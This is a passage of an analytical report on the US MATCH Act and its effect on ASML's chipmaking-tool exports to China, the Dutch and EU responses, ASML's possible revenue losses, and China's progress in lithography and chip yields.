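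Neither definition is limited to tools, so the ban on supplying listed factories could extend to spare parts, software and some chemicals. It would probably cover a replacement laser for an immersion machine, since the laser contains chips, although ChinaTalk said the wording was too vague to be sure. "Servicing" is defined just as broadly and includes remote diagnostics, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice. If ASML's engineers were barred from travelling to a Shanghai factory, they could not help it by video call instead.

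The House bill would also let the agencies control a foreign machine without claiming jurisdiction over it, by restricting the use of "essential components" already subject to American law. For example, they could forbid Cymer to supply lasers for any machine bound for China.

A toolmaker would struggle to challenge these measures in an American court because the House bill adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies.

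### Two bills, and a softer third

The Senate bill has the same 150-day timetable but differs from the House bill on several points.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers American rules for an ally | The agencies can't certify that the allies have matched | The agencies certify that diplomacy with that country has failed and that delay would harm American security |
| American content that counts | Any controlled content | Any content |
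| Chinese output that keeps a tool off the list | High volume | Enough for 75% of demand in the countries of concern |
| Incentives for allies | Agencies must assess them | Agencies must assess "positive" ones, which the bill describes as part of the best path to agreement |
| Expiry | Five years | None |

The first difference matters most. The House bill applies American rules automatically unless the allies have adopted matching controls, while the Senate bill applies them only if officials formally declare that diplomacy has failed. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could withhold that declaration. It would miss a legal deadline, but the bill would impose no new restrictions on ASML.

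The 75% test is demanding. If buyers in the countries of concern wanted 200 etching machines of some type a year, Chinese companies would have to be able to make 150, good enough that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would willingly use them. Both bills apply their tests as of the date of enactment, so a tool that China learned to make two years later would apparently stay on the list.

Lawmakers then scaled the act back, removing several of the broad restrictions on tools but keeping the countrywide one on ASML's immersion machines, according to *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*. One of the dropped restrictions apparently covered equipment from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. According to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, servicing at listed factories would still need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse it.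 Foreign companies still could not sell to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC factories that Washington has barred from using American tools.

By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the MATCH Act, and senators planned to add the act to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Legislators often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress almost always passes it. This year the defence bill has been unusually contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposing it over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before.

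The act gained a supporter on 3 December, when Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the act was too broad, needed amending and might have to wait until 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. He still expected Congress to support further limits on China's access to advanced chip technology.

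In the April text, the list of factories includes those of any company with a "collaboration agreement" with Hua Hong, even if the factories are outside China. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, agreed in 2024 to have Hua Hong make some of its chips. Read literally, the bill would have stopped ASML from supplying STMicroelectronics' factories in France, which the sponsors surely did not intend.

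Hours after Gallego's remarks appeared, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, the former official who testified about gaps in allied controls, said the act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He did not name the tools, but his description fits a ban on immersion machines. The text also pressures allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary.

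The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. If Congress passes it, the president must still sign it.

### The sponsors' case

According to Shepardson and Freifeld, Baumgartner said the act would stop China from buying the world's best chipmaking tools. The sponsors also want companies from different countries to face the same rules. Both original bills call for a "level global playing field", and American toolmakers have complained for years that they don't have one.

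That complaint is fair about servicing, because ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service China's most advanced factories and American toolmakers can't. That is why ChinaTalk considers the servicing clause the critical part of the act. The complaint also applies to sales of ordinary etching and deposition tools.

The argument about fairness to American companies doesn't apply to immersion machines, because no American company makes them. A countrywide ban on those machines has to be justified by the security argument that they are the most important tools China can still buy for making advanced chips. The scaled-back draft is less even-handed than the original bill, which would also have cost Lam Research sales across China. The newer draft dropped restrictions on some tools that American companies make but kept the one on ASML's immersion machines.

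### The Dutch case

The Dutch government has objected to the act for most of the year. By late June, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had left one meeting visibly irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected the act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considered the US claim over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

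Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some asked for protection at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026), parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced on 4 December that the cabinet would also write. Other European governments have supported the Dutch position.

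ABC News reported that Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements already exist. He is largely right about new machines. Every immersion model ASML sells already needs a Dutch licence, so the government can refuse any sale it considers dangerous, though it and Congress disagree about which sales are. His argument is weaker for maintenance, because Dutch law leaves most servicing unrestricted and the government has no comparable way to stop it case by case.

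The sovereignty objection would still apply even if the two governments agreed on every sale. A Dutch minister who refuses a licence today can approve the next one if circumstances change. Under the act, the minister could still decide, but American officials would review the decision and could restore their own controls if they thought the Netherlands had become too lenient.

ASML has repeatedly called the act a bad idea. The company would lose business, and it argues that a ban would also speed up the development of Chinese machines.

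### Japan's silence

Neither the Japanese government nor Japan's main toolmakers appear to have campaigned publicly against the act, though IO+ names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies it could affect. A ban on immersion machines would apply to Nikon's as well as ASML's, and Tokyo Electron could lose sales of ordinary tools to listed factories. Tokyo Electron had $1.23 billion of sales to already restricted Chinese companies in 2024, which gives a rough idea of the scale of sales at risk.

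Japan has plausible reasons for keeping quiet. It wants American support in its dispute with China over Taiwan, so this is a bad time to attack a bill with supporters in both parties in Congress. The softer draft also seems to have removed a restriction that would have hurt Tokyo Electron, and Japan benefits from Dutch lobbying without joining in. None of this shows that Japan would match the American controls, and Japanese officials may be making the same objections in private.

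### How much could ASML lose?

Two financial firms have published estimates, and both describe a stricter version of the act than the softened one.

Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on selling immersion machines to China and servicing them there would cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%, according to *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. These estimates don't account for machines that ASML could sell elsewhere instead. The lost revenue would be €4.6–4.9 billion, based on ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion.

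ABC News reported that Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that €5–7 billion in sales was at risk. That is 15–21% of 2025 sales, so the two estimates are reasonably close.

Bank of America assumed that China provided about 29% of ASML's sales, so its estimate implies that the ban would remove roughly half of ASML's Chinese revenue. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026, so losing half would cost it 10% of revenue. That is a smaller share than Bank of America's estimate implies for 2025, but about the same amount in euros, because ASML's total sales have grown. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the loss would be €4.7 billion a year.

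Morningstar also thinks that ASML could replace most of the lost Chinese demand, because customers elsewhere want more machines than it can supply. A new scanner that can't go to Shanghai can usually go to Taiwan or Arizona, but ASML can't redirect the revenue it earns from servicing machines already in China. If the current boom in AI chips faded, losing its Chinese customers would also hurt ASML much more.

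The loss would therefore hurt ASML but not ruin it, and the Dutch government is probably less worried about the company's survival than about who decides what it can export.

### What if the Netherlands refuses?

If the act passes with the original deadlines and the Dutch government changes nothing, the agencies would put the Netherlands on their list on 19 May 2027. BIS would then withdraw the Dutch exemption, and ASML would need an American licence to send the €60 million machine to China. BIS would refuse the licence even if the Dutch government had approved the sale.

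ASML would probably comply, because so much of its business depends on the United States. Washington would then get the control it wanted without Dutch agreement, and the Dutch government would have lost the argument without having to impose the ban itself.

Compliance would be much less certain if the Dutch government or the European Union ordered ASML to ignore the American rules. Washington would then have to decide how severely to punish a supplier that TSMC, Samsung and Intel can't replace. A less drastic option, under the clause on essential components, is for BIS to stop Cymer's lasers from going into machines for China while allowing the parts that ASML needs for other customers' EUV machines. ASML might turn to Japan's Gigaphoton for its Chinese orders, so this would work better if Japan had agreed to help.

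Overruling an allied government would still have drawbacks for the United States. That government might share less licensing information or refuse the next US request, on a subject where American law is less useful. It would also be harder to persuade it to add new kinds of tools to its control list, including tools that contain no Cymer laser.

The administration also might not go through with it. BIS has been able to end the Dutch and Japanese exemption without Congress since December 2024, and it has chosen not to. The administration has also suspended export rules to protect its truce with China, which might well object to a new ban on immersion machines. The House wording would require the agencies to act, but the limits on judicial review that protect BIS from lawsuits by toolmakers would also make it hard for anyone to use the courts to force BIS to comply. Congress would mostly have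 to rely on hearings and budgets.

### Does a deadline help?

A deadline makes the American threat more believable because it gives US officials less choice about whether to carry it out. In the worked example of two suppliers, the ally gains 6 by selling. If denying the sale would also bring a loss of 3 from Chinese retaliation, a penalty of 12 deters the ally only if it thinks the penalty is more than 75% likely. It may not think so if the president can quietly let the matter drop, but a legal duty to act might convince it.

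The act would also address part of the allies' complaint that Washington can't be trusted to restrain its own companies. BIS would have to control listed American tools by the same date, and officials could not easily trade those controls away at the next summit with Xi. The requirement covers only tools, so Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China.

With a public deadline, however, Chinese factories know exactly how long they have left to buy. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion machines a year, they could receive about 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240. The sponsors anticipated this problem, but the original bills require the agencies to report steps against stockpiling only if they use the waiver. For the first 150 days, it would be up to the Dutch government to slow the shipments, and it would have little reason to do so.

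The Act also offers allies little in return. Both original bills would have officials assess incentives, but neither provides money or promises any specific benefit. An ally that matches the controls gets only the chance that Washington will leave its companies alone, and one that matches them partly may get nothing.

The worked example also assumes that an ally which refuses to deny sales gets to keep them. Under the act, ASML would lose the Chinese sales either way, so the Dutch government would be choosing whether the ban came from The Hague or from Washington. If it passed its own ban, China could blame it directly and might restrict exports of rare earths or car parts in response. If it refused and ASML obeyed the American rules, Dutch ministers could tell Beijing that they had fought the ban and lost. The threat could therefore backfire by giving the Dutch government a reason to refuse.

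The more certain the American rules are, the stronger that reason to refuse becomes. A country would match them mainly to keep the licensing decision at home, but a Dutch licensing office with a standing policy of denial would have very little left to decide. The deadline would therefore probably help Washington stop sales of immersion machines but make it harder to get a Dutch minister to sign an agreement to stop them.

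## What power does the European Union have in the AI chip supply chain?

The European Union (EU) writes the list of machines that need an export licence in all 27 member states, and it can retaliate against a country that puts economic pressure on one of them. But only the Dutch government can grant or refuse ASML a licence. Europe buys nearly all its AI chips from American companies, so in a serious dispute over ASML's machines, it could lose access to the chips that those machines help to make.

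### Who decides on an export

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, usually called the dual-use regulation, contains a common list of goods, software and technology that exporters need a licence to send out of the EU. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to computers and aerospace, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*. National authorities decide on each licence application.

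Export control is only partly a national power. The EU's export control regulation is a trade law, and under the EU treaties only the EU can legislate on trade with the rest of the world. National officials issue licences because the regulation gives them that job. But the treaties also leave national security to the member states. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* calls this arrangement "shared sovereignty" and presents the Dutch controls of 2023 as a success for it. The Dutch controls are an odd example, since the same paper says the Dutch acted at the request of the United States.

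EU member states have little control over each other's export licences. A government can ask another to refuse a licence if the export would harm its own essential security, but the other government only has to discuss the request for up to ten working days. The government making the request has a veto only if the goods are on its territory. Before approving a sale, a government must also consult any member state that refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years. None of these rules lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, overturn a Dutch decision.

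Goods outside the common list can still need a licence if they are for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, which member states interpret differently. The military-use rule is much better suited to a known military order than to a commercial chip factory whose output might end up in a weapon.

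Member states also differ on whether an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods when it only has grounds to suspect such a use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 of them require one, as does Belgium in two of its regions. The other 11, including the Netherlands, Germany and France, do not, though an exporter there that knows of such a use has to report it.

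The regulation restricts servicing less than sales. Engineers need a licence to give technical help with listed goods only if the goods are for those same weapons or military uses. The regulation's preamble also places cross-border technical assistance under EU competence. To match an American ban on servicing, the Dutch government could restrict exports of spare parts and software, but it might need a change in EU law to stop an engineer from repairing a scanner in Shanghai. Such a change would be hard to arrange in the 150 days that the MATCH Act allows.

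### How one country can use another's list

Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control goods that are not on the common list. The Dutch government used it in 2023 to control ASML's immersion machines. One of the two permitted grounds is public security, which includes preventing terrorism, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2021).

Article 10 lets other EU governments require a licence for items on one member state's national control list. Suppose a factory in Dresden wants to sell a used NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion machines, to a buyer in China. The machine is on the Dutch list but not the common EU list, the Dutch rule covers exports from the Netherlands, and Germany has no control of its own on that model. The factory can therefore lawfully export the machine unless German officials intervene. They can require a licence because the machine is on the Dutch list,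 provided they tell the exporter in advance, as the law firm Sidley (2021) explains. They then judge the application by their own standards.

Other governments could not use the Dutch list until the Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023). The Dutch controls had taken effect seven weeks earlier. More national lists followed. In February 2024 France added controls on quantum computers and equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components, according to the National Law Review.

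### What the 2025 update changed

Euronews (2023) reported in March 2023 that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the trade commissioner, thought the Dutch controls could become EU-wide, which they did two and a half years later.

The Commission updates the EU's common export control list itself, and the European Parliament and the member states then have two months to object. Updates were delayed because the regulation ties them to commitments that member states have accepted in bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia was blocking new entries. In September 2025 the Commission stopped waiting for formal agreement there and added quantum computers, advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking tool, including ASML's newer immersion machines.

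The update closed the gap in the Dresden example for those newer machines. An exporter in any member state now needs a licence to export them, even if local officials have not sent a warning. The NXT:1980i is still not on the common list, so a government that wants to block a sale must act on its own or use the Dutch entry.

The update did not create a common licensing policy. Dutch and German officials could reach opposite decisions on applications to export the same model to the same buyer. If the United States wants Europe to refuse export licences for all immersion machines bound for China, it therefore still has to persuade national governments. In practice that means the Dutch government, because ASML applies to it for licences.

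### What Europe sells and what it has to buy

| Part of the supply chain | Europe's position |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and the main seller of immersion ones |
| Optics and lasers | Zeiss and Trumpf, both German, make essential parts of ASML's EUV machines |
| Research | imec, in Belgium, develops manufacturing methods for future chips |
| Design software | Three companies run from the United States dominate; Germany's Siemens owns one of them |
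| AI chips | American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design nearly all of them |
| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European market, and European companies about 15% |

The cloud shares are Synergy Research Group's, for 2025.

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the toolmakers all pay to test new materials and processes at imec, a Belgian research center whose revenue passed €1 billion in 2024. This gives Europe influence over the chips of the 2030s but little over today's, because an American company's factories would keep running if imec shut it out.

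American controls have applied to Siemens's design software even though the company is German. In May 2025 the United States imposed a short-lived licence requirement that covered Siemens's design software business, which operates from Oregon, and its two American rivals.

Europe has some advanced chip manufacturing. Intel uses EUV machines at its factory in Leixlip, Ireland, to make its own processors. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, but it will make chips for cars and industry, several generations behind those used for AI. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected the EU to have 11.7% of world chip production by 2030, compared with an official target of 20%.

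Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, according to its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, cited in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). Europe hardly uses the chipmaking machines it produces. If ASML stopped selling to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, no European chip industry would be ready to buy the machines and supply the missing chips.

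Europe also depends on American AI models. In June 2026 the US government made the American company Anthropic cut foreign users off from its best models. Casteels reports that Europeans had no access to them for nearly three weeks, until talks between the company and the government ended the restrictions.

### When Washington divided the EU in two

The AI diffusion rule shows how American controls on chips could have affected Europe. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control the sale of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It put ten EU member states in a favoured group that could buy the chips without limit: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It capped sales to the other seventeen, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece.

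BIS expressed the cap in units of total processing performance, the measure it also uses for the H200. Each capped country could import 790 million units through 2027. At about 15,800 units a chip, that gives:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

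These caps conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely between member states. A company in Berlin sending a large shipment of Nvidia chips to its own data centre in Warsaw would have had to stay within Poland's cap or get American permission. The EU's trade and technology commissioners objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

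In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It cited damage to relations with the "second-tier" countries as one reason, so the complaints may have helped. But Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, and a new administration was glad to drop its predecessor's policy. The EU made no concession to get the rule withdrawn, and it has no assurance that Washington won't issue another. The rules on chipmaking tools still treat member states differently, since the exemption for exporters leaves out Cyprus and Malta.

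### The promise to buy American chips

Three months later the EU made a broader trade deal with the United States. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with Washington to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States", to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

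The statement is not a binding treaty, and the Commission can't order private companies to buy Nvidia's products. It was still politically important because it also capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. EU ministers and American officials reaffirmed the deal that November, according to the Council of the EU (2025).

Spending $40 billion on chips gives a buyer little influence, because Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and didn't need to make concessions to keep a customer. The money would pay for more than a million chips at an assumed $35,000 each, but Nvidia alone had revenue of $46.7 billion in the quarter that ended just before the statement.

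The security promise could matter more in the present dispute. American officials can argue that the EU has already agreed to follow US standards and that the MATCH Act only enforces that agreement. The European answer is that the passage concerns protecting the American chips that Europe buys, and that a promise to work together doesn't allow one side to write the rules alone. The text supports the European reading better, because it ties the requirements to chip exports and doesn't mention chipmaking tools.

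### Gigafactories full of imported chips

The Commission's main plan for reducing Europe's dependence on foreign AI is to help pay for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. It announced the plan in February 2025 for up to five sites and has since enlarged it. Each site should hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the largest public AI computing centres the EU was then building.

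At $35,000 each, the chips for one gigafactory would cost $3.5 billion. Under the diffusion rule, a single gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice as many chips as the country's cap allowed, so without American consent the plan could hardly have gone ahead outside the ten favoured states.

Europe has companies that design processors, such as SiPearl in France, but none sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips, and SiPearl relies on TSMC for manufacturing. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies access to computers in Europe under European management, but Europe would still be subject to American export rules. Under BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres, a gigafactory's operator would probably have to seek US approval before taking on a large Chinese customer, even though European taxpayers had helped pay for the facility.

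### The response to the MATCH Act

EU trade ministers discussed the MATCH Act in Brussels on 30 November 2026. Xinhua, citing Politico, reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters afterwards that the EU had "serious concerns" about it. He offered closer coordination with the United States "through dialogue and on an equal footing".

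The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined part of the ministers' meeting by video, and Šefčovič said the EU had given him the same message, according to a German news agency report in BÖRSE ONLINE. Šefčovič added that the EU would do everything in its power to protect European interests.

He also said that European export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". But Casteels reports that in July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there and could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring. No public evidence supports Lutnick's suspicion. Congress mainly objects to sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, so proof that nothing had leaked would not satisfy it.

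Zeiss, which has a direct interest in the matter, warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies and could disrupt global chip supply chains. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, described China as an important market and production hub for both Zeiss and Trumpf, and found the German government reluctant to go along with ever more American requests. Under the MATCH Act, Germany would have to match the American controls too.

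French President Emmanuel Macron also gave his support, in addition to the trade ministers. Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he called for European solidarity with any member state under economic pressure when he met Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten in Paris on 2 December. Macron did not name the United States.

Neither Macron nor Šefčovič announced a countermeasure. But officials in Brussels were preparing for a possible trade confrontation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

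### Ordering ASML to disobey

The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU wrote it in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute covers only the laws listed in its annex, which do not include American export controls on chipmaking.

The Commission can add a law to the annex by itself, and the addition stands unless the Parliament or a large majority of member states objects within two months. This makes it the easiest countermeasure to start. If the Commission added the MATCH Act, ASML would break EU law if it refused a Chinese order because BIS told it to. EU courts could not enforce American penalties against ASML, and the company could sue for any losses the American rules caused it.

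The statute worked badly the last time the EU relied on it. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions on foreign companies that did business there. The Commission added those sanctions to the statute's annex, but the French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project, and many other companies left Iran too. They feared losing American banks and customers more than they feared a European fine. A company can also claim that it dropped a customer for ordinary commercial reasons, which is hard to disprove.

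ASML could also ask the Commission for permission to obey the US law, which the statute allows if disobeying a foreign law would cause a company serious damage. Losing Cymer's light sources would easily meet that standard. The Commission would then have to either exempt the company it was trying to protect or make it risk its EUV business to keep Chinese sales, which bring in about a fifth of its revenue.

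Even so, adding the MATCH Act to the annex might have some effect before anyone broke a rule. American officials are counting on ASML to comply quietly. If ASML needed the Commission's permission to comply, those officials would have to deal with the EU first.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU also has a law for retaliating against economic pressure, the anti-coercion instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It covers cases in which a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because it would apply American rules to ASML unless the Dutch government changed its own. American officials would reply that they are regulating American technology for security reasons.

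The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide, normally within eight weeks, whether it amounts to coercion.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to the pressure.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, unless a large majority of member states opposes them. It can choose tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, or limits on services, investment and intellectual property.

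A finding of coercion needs a "qualified majority" of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it on 30 November have about 203 million people, or 45% of the total. Adding Italy and Spain would take them past the population threshold, but they would still need seven more countries, most of which have no company that the MATCH Act would seriously affect.

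The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is usually hard to use because coercion affects only some member states at a time. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, lists 27 known episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest directly affected seven countries, and 12 member states do not appear in the data at all. Governments that are not under pressure worry about the cost of retaliation, so they hesitate even to say that coercion has occurred, although saying so costs them nothing by itself. The paper proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that member states keep control of the response.

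The timetable is also a problem. Suppose the MATCH Act became law on 20 December 2026 and the Commission opened an examination the same day. The first step would take four months, to 20 April 2027, and the second eight weeks, to 15 June. The American deadline for allied governments would have passed on 19 May, before the EU began the negotiations in step three. The Commission could work faster, and it could start earlier because the EU's law covers threats, but only if the member states wanted it to.

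Some Dutch politicians wanted to use the instrument before it existed. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament, proposed a motion in October 2023 to invoke it over American restrictions on ASML, according to IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU*. Van der Lugt (2024) made the legal case in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, arguing that the Dutch government had settled the security question in June 2023 when it chose which machines to control. In her view, the dispute became one about trade, which is the EU's responsibility, when the United States claimed control over older models that October. Her argument is stronger today, because the 2023 rule exempted countries that put the machines on their own control lists, whereas the MATCH Act would let American officials review how the Dutch used their list.

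The harm to Europe would depend on the countermeasure. Tariffs on American goods would raise prices for European buyers and could end the 15% ceiling on American tariffs, which affects far more European companies than the MATCH Act does. Excluding American cloud companies from public contracts would hurt those companies, but many governments have no ready alternative. The Commission has promised a "solidarity mechanism" this month to help member states that face economic pressure. The mechanism could make retaliation easier to support, though officials developed it mostly with China in mind.

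### Withholding machines or maintenance

The most drastic response would be to stop supplying American chip factories. A general EU licence lets companies send most listed goods to the United States and a few other close partners without applying for each shipment. The Commission could take the United States off that licence. ASML would then need an individual Dutch licence for every listed scanner it sent to Arizona or Oregon, and Dutch officials could delay or refuse the applications.

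Restricting exports under the dual-use regulation would require the Commission and the Dutch government to act together. Dutch officials would also have to explain how a sale to Intel threatened security, since the regulation is not meant for commercial retaliation. The anti-coercion instrument would be a safer legal basis because it explicitly allows export restrictions as a countermeasure. In theory, the EU could use it to impose a restriction that the Netherlands opposed.

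Withholding new machines would take a long time to hurt chipmakers, because their existing factories would keep working and the shortage would only gradually affect their expansion. Stopping maintenance would hurt them much sooner, since EUV machines need constant attention. But many of the engineers who service American factories work for ASML's American subsidiaries, which must obey American law, and ASML keeps spare parts near its customers, so an EU order might not stop their work quickly.

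The larger difficulty is that most American AI chips are made in Taiwan. To reduce Nvidia's output in the near term, Europe would have to withhold maintenance from TSMC, which has no part in the dispute. This would also cut the supply of chips for Europe's own gigafactories. The United States could retaliate by blocking Cymer's exports of EUV parts to ASML.

### Is ASML a bargaining chip?

Those who think the EU has bargaining power point out that nobody can make the most advanced chips at scale without ASML. Van der Lugt calls lithography the EU's best means of obtaining the chip technology it still lacks, and thinks member states failed to see this. She says the largest of them were busy in 2023 with American subsidies that threatened their carmakers, and the Dutch could expect little help. According to Casteels, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, similarly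 argue that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines out of China, Europe has something to trade.

ASML's managers have asked for more European support without proposing to use the company's machines as leverage. Fouquet said Europe should "decide for itself what it wants", according to van Gerven's *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* (2025), and warned that leading European companies might leave if they did not get the support they needed. Another ASML representative, quoted in IO+'s *ASML asks for more active involvement from the EU*, wanted governments to act together but described the EU as a "challenger" that lacked the staff to compete with the great powers.

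Casteels argues that Europe has little leverage over the supply chain. ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, its light source comes from San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over its products. He argues that the Dutch government has restrained ASML only under American pressure, and that it responded to the MATCH Act by sending a delegation to lobby against it. He adds that people who speak of European leverage usually mean Dutch leverage, because the United States can deal with the Dutch government alone.

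Casteels is right that Europe would struggle to extract concessions by threatening to withhold ASML's machines. Withholding them would hurt Europe at least as much as the United States, so American officials would doubt the threat, just as Dutch officials can doubt an American threat to shut ASML down. But he underrates ASML's value as a defence. BIS exempted the Netherlands in December 2024 partly because the Dutch government controlled key tools, and lawmakers have already softened the MATCH Act once. Malaysia and Singapore also host toolmaking factories but have no company like ASML, and they got no exemption.

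Two recent papers propose that Europe use this position to negotiate over China. The Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry* (9 December 2026) urges European governments to reject the MATCH Act's unilateral approach and seek a deal with Washington. It argues that Europe is more united and more hawkish on China than ever, and that similar bills will follow even if this one fails. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, also sees room for a deal, in which European governments would follow through on their tough talk about reducing dependence on China.

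Reiners also identifies the main obstacle, which is that European governments do not share the American interest in holding back Chinese AI. They want to protect their industries from Chinese overproduction and sudden cuts in supplies. European companies benefit when Chinese models compete with those of the big American laboratories. A deal on subsidised cars and rare earths might therefore be fairly easy, but one on servicing immersion machines would require Europe to accept an aim it mostly doesn't share.

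A bargain that exchanged Dutch export controls for secure European access to AI chips would need both the European Commission and the Dutch government in the same negotiation. The Commission can negotiate over tariffs and chip purchases for all 27 member countries, but it can't promise that Dutch officials will refuse an export licence, while the Dutch government can promise that but can't negotiate over tariffs. The US government has usually preferred to talk to the two separately.

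## How long can the allies' hold on chipmaking tools last?

The Dutch and Japanese hold on chipmaking tools is already weakening in steps such as etching and deposition, where Chinese companies sell tools that can replace many foreign ones. Chinese companies are much further behind in lithography. By late 2026 they had delivered about five immersion DUV machines for testing and had no EUV machine that could make a chip. The hold on immersion machines will therefore probably last into the early 2030s, and the hold on EUV machines for longer.

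### What Chinese factories have made so far

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips on immersion machines it bought from ASML. Its best process in mass production, N+3, is in the seven-nanometre class. Lee's *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (2026) reports that a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, showed denser transistors than before but a large efficiency gap with foreign rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should raise that density by only about 20%. SMIC has also tried to make five-nanometre chips, but apparently too few of them work, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

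Yield, the share of chips that work, is the most uncertain number. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes SMIC's yields on Huawei's most advanced designs as often low and inconsistent. Epoch AI uses a yield of 70% for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, but only as an assumption to show why size matters. If defects are spread evenly over a wafer, a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

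yield of large chip = (yield of small chip)^(large area / small area)

On that assumption, a chip of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12%. This helps explain why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, combines two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. The previous model used two dies of about 665 square millimetres. By the same formula, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

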